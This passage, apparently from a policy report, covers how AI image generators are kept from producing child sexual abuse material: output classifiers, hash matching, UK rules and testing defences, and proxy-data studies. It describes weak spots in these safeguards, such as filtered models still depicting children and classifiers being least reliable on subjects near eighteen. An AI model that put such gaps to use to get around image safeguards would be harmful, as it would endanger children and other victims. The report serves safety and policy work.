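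The classifier's threshold should therefore determine which cases a person examines, and that person should decide whether the company has to report. The separate labels can make the report more useful to investigators by showing whether a user uploaded what looked like a photograph of a real child or only typed a description, which a single "illegal" label wouldn't show.

### Hash matching

Companies have long been able to detect known CSAM without collecting it themselves, by using hashes. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a file. A perceptual hash, which Mai and colleagues describe as a compact fingerprint, also matches images that look similar. An organisation such as the IWF examines an illegal image once and adds its hash to a list. A company can then hash each file on its service and compare the result with the list.

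Hash matching works well for uploads, for images that people share repeatedly and for cleaning training data. The developers of LAION-5B, a large public dataset for training image generators, used hashes of known CSAM to remove some of it. But a hash match requires somebody to have found the image before. A generator normally produces new images whose hashes aren't on any list, so hash matching will miss almost all of them.

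Hash lists can also cover intimate images of adults, as Ofcom's *Detecting intimate image abuse* (2026) recommends for certain services. If a victim has submitted the image, a match provides evidence about consent that the picture itself cannot.

British rules are starting to reflect the limits of hashes. Ofcom's *Online Safety* (2026), published in November, extends hash matching to more services and recommends that some also use technology that can detect previously unidentified CSAM. *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (Martin, 2026) reports that the requirement to look for new material, which would take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves it, covers only publicly shared content on large platforms. Images that a chatbot returns privately to one user therefore seem to fall outside it.

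A company that wants to detect new material can buy a classifier instead of building one. Anthropic's guidance mentions Safer, a product from the child-protection organisation Thorn that combines hash matching with classifiers for new CSAM and signs of grooming. The buyer still has to find out how well the product works on the company's own outputs, and hash lists don't solve that problem.

### Why a company cannot simply test on real cases

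Measuring recall requires known violations. In the million-output example, the classifier misses an average of 0.1 violations among about 999,000 unflagged outputs, so checking 10,000 of them at random would have about a 0.1% chance of finding one. If the classifier instead catches every violation in a test set of about 300 known violations, a tester can be 95% confident that it catches at least 99% of violations.

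A company generally can't collect 300 examples of CSAM, because neither US nor English law lets an ordinary developer keep a private collection to improve its software. Photorealistic images of invented children are also illegal in England and may be illegal in the United States, so using them instead wouldn't solve the problem.

Testing the generator carries a similar risk. The tester learns something from a refusal without producing anything illegal, but if the model complies, the tester has found a weakness by creating an image the law prohibits. Mai and colleagues note that the United States has no exemption for such tests.

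Tests on adults are easier because consent is possible. A company can hire adults who agree to the use of their photographs, then check whether the system recognises a request to undress a real person. It should still get their specific consent to any intimate image the test might produce, and decide in advance who can see such images and when to delete them.

Researchers are also looking for ways to assess a model without generating anything. Mai and colleagues describe feeding random noise through an image generator and a small add-on file, recording the internal activity, and using the pattern to judge whether the add-on specialises in CSAM. A second method measures how well a model can reconstruct lawful images that represent concepts it isn't expected to have learned. These approaches could help websites that host models screen uploads without creating illegal images. However, they identify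 specialised models and don't measure how often safeguards fail, which a company with a general-purpose generator needs to know.

### The UK's testing defence

England and Wales have begun to address this problem. Section 111 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 came into force on 29 June, according to the text this report lists under the Ministry of Justice. It lets the Secretary of State make regulations that provide defences for people the government has authorised, but it doesn't itself permit any testing.

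The regulations can cover tests of whether someone made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, and tests of whether a technology could be used to create it. They can attach conditions to an authorisation, impose fees, and make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine.

The defence could eventually cover many offences, including making and possessing indecent images of children, possessing prohibited drawings, and creating intimate images of adults without consent. The government's original proposal covered only child sexual abuse material. *L Hanson to L Davies of Gower*, a minister's letter to another member of the House of Lords, explains that the new clauses extended it to extreme pornography, non-consensual intimate images and advice on grooming.

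The list of offences leaves out section 67H, the new offence covering adults who pretend to be under sixteen. The Act allows ministers to add that section to the list. Unless they do, a tester whose image fell only under section 67H would have to rely on its separate defence of having a legitimate reason.

AI developers and charities such as the IWF could become authorised testers, according to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025) describes plans for a group that would work to protect sensitive data, prevent leaks and support researchers whom the testing might distress.

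None of this is operating yet. Parliament must approve the regulations in draft, according to a memorandum published by UK Parliament, and in November 2026 Mai and colleagues wrote that the government had not yet implemented the defence. A company that generated an illegal image in a test today couldn't rely on the defence.

Even when it is operating, the defence may not cover all of the work. The definition fits well when a developer checks whether a generator and its output classifier together let prohibited images through. Building a collection of CSAM to train the classifier is harder to describe as testing whether a technology can create such material. The regulations might cover it as an activity "in connection with" a test, but a developer would want written confirmation first.

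### Proxy data and the filtering study

Until researchers can lawfully test on real cases, they use proxy data, which is lawful material that stands in for the unlawful kind. The December 2025 study by Creţu and colleagues, for example, examined whether developers can stop image generators from producing CSAM by removing pictures of children from the training data. Removing only CSAM may not be enough, because a model that has learned about children and about adult sexual content separately may be able to combine them.

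The researchers used "a child wearing glasses" as their proxy, with glasses standing in for sexual content. Like nudity, glasses can affect how recognisable a person is and whether viewers see the person as a child, but they raise no ethical concerns. The researchers trained image generators from scratch on two public datasets, once with all the pictures and once after automated filtering. People then judged whether the generated images showed a child wearing glasses and estimated the child's age.

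The filters removed more than a quarter of each dataset but left an estimated 9,800 pictures of children in the smaller one and about 519,000 in the larger. Filtering made the proxy image only slightly harder to produce. The researchers concluded that current methods offer limited protection for models that a company keeps on its own servers and none for models that people can download and modify.

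The children that the filtered models did produce looked at least six years older. This moves subjects closer to eighteen, where an output classifier's judgement of age is least reliable. Filtering also had side effects, such as making the models worse at depicting playgrounds and less likely to show young women when someone asked for a woman or a mother.

The study is good evidence that automated filters miss many pictures of children, because it measured this directly on actual photographs and drawings. Its conclusion about CSAM is less certain because the study used glasses as a proxy for sexual content. Glasses are a small object common in ordinary pictures of children, whereas sexual content changes much more of an image, so one combination might be easier for a model than the other.

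The models were also much smaller than commercial ones. The researchers argue that this makes their result conservative, since more images of children would remain in a larger dataset after filtering, and a larger model would be better at combining what it had learned. This argument about size is reasonable, but it doesn't show that glasses are a good substitute for sexual content.

An output classifier built from separate labels has the same weakness. The age label is learned from ordinary pictures of children and the sexual-content label from pictures of adults, so the training data contains no examples of the combination the classifier is supposed to detect. Accuracy on each kind of lawful material doesn't guarantee accuracy on the combination. Mai and colleagues list, among the field's open problems, the question of when proxy results apply to real threats.

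A developer can reduce the uncertainty by using several different proxies. If a classifier detects children equally well in sports clothes, in hospital and in paintings, its judgement of age probably doesn't depend much on the setting. If the results vary widely, the developer has reason to distrust all of them. The developer can also measure false positives properly using only lawful material, such as medical illustrations, family photographs, survivors' accounts and images of consenting adults who look young.

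The best evidence of the classifier's recall would come from an organisation that already has legal authority to handle CSAM. The developer could send the classifier to that organisation, which could test it and return only the totals, so no illegal image would have to leave its custody. The organisation should break the totals down by age group and realism, since a single average could hide poor performance on older teenagers, whose ages are hardest to judge.

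The developer then has to decide how much to publish. A detailed account of a classifier's failures could help both other companies and offenders. Computer security researchers usually tell the affected company about a flaw and wait for a fix before they publish. Mai and colleagues point out that generative AI misuse has no body to coordinate disclosure, as computer security does, and that the operators of nudification services do not want to fix what researchers find. A developer can publish its overall error rates and test design, and share specific failures only with organisations it has vetted.
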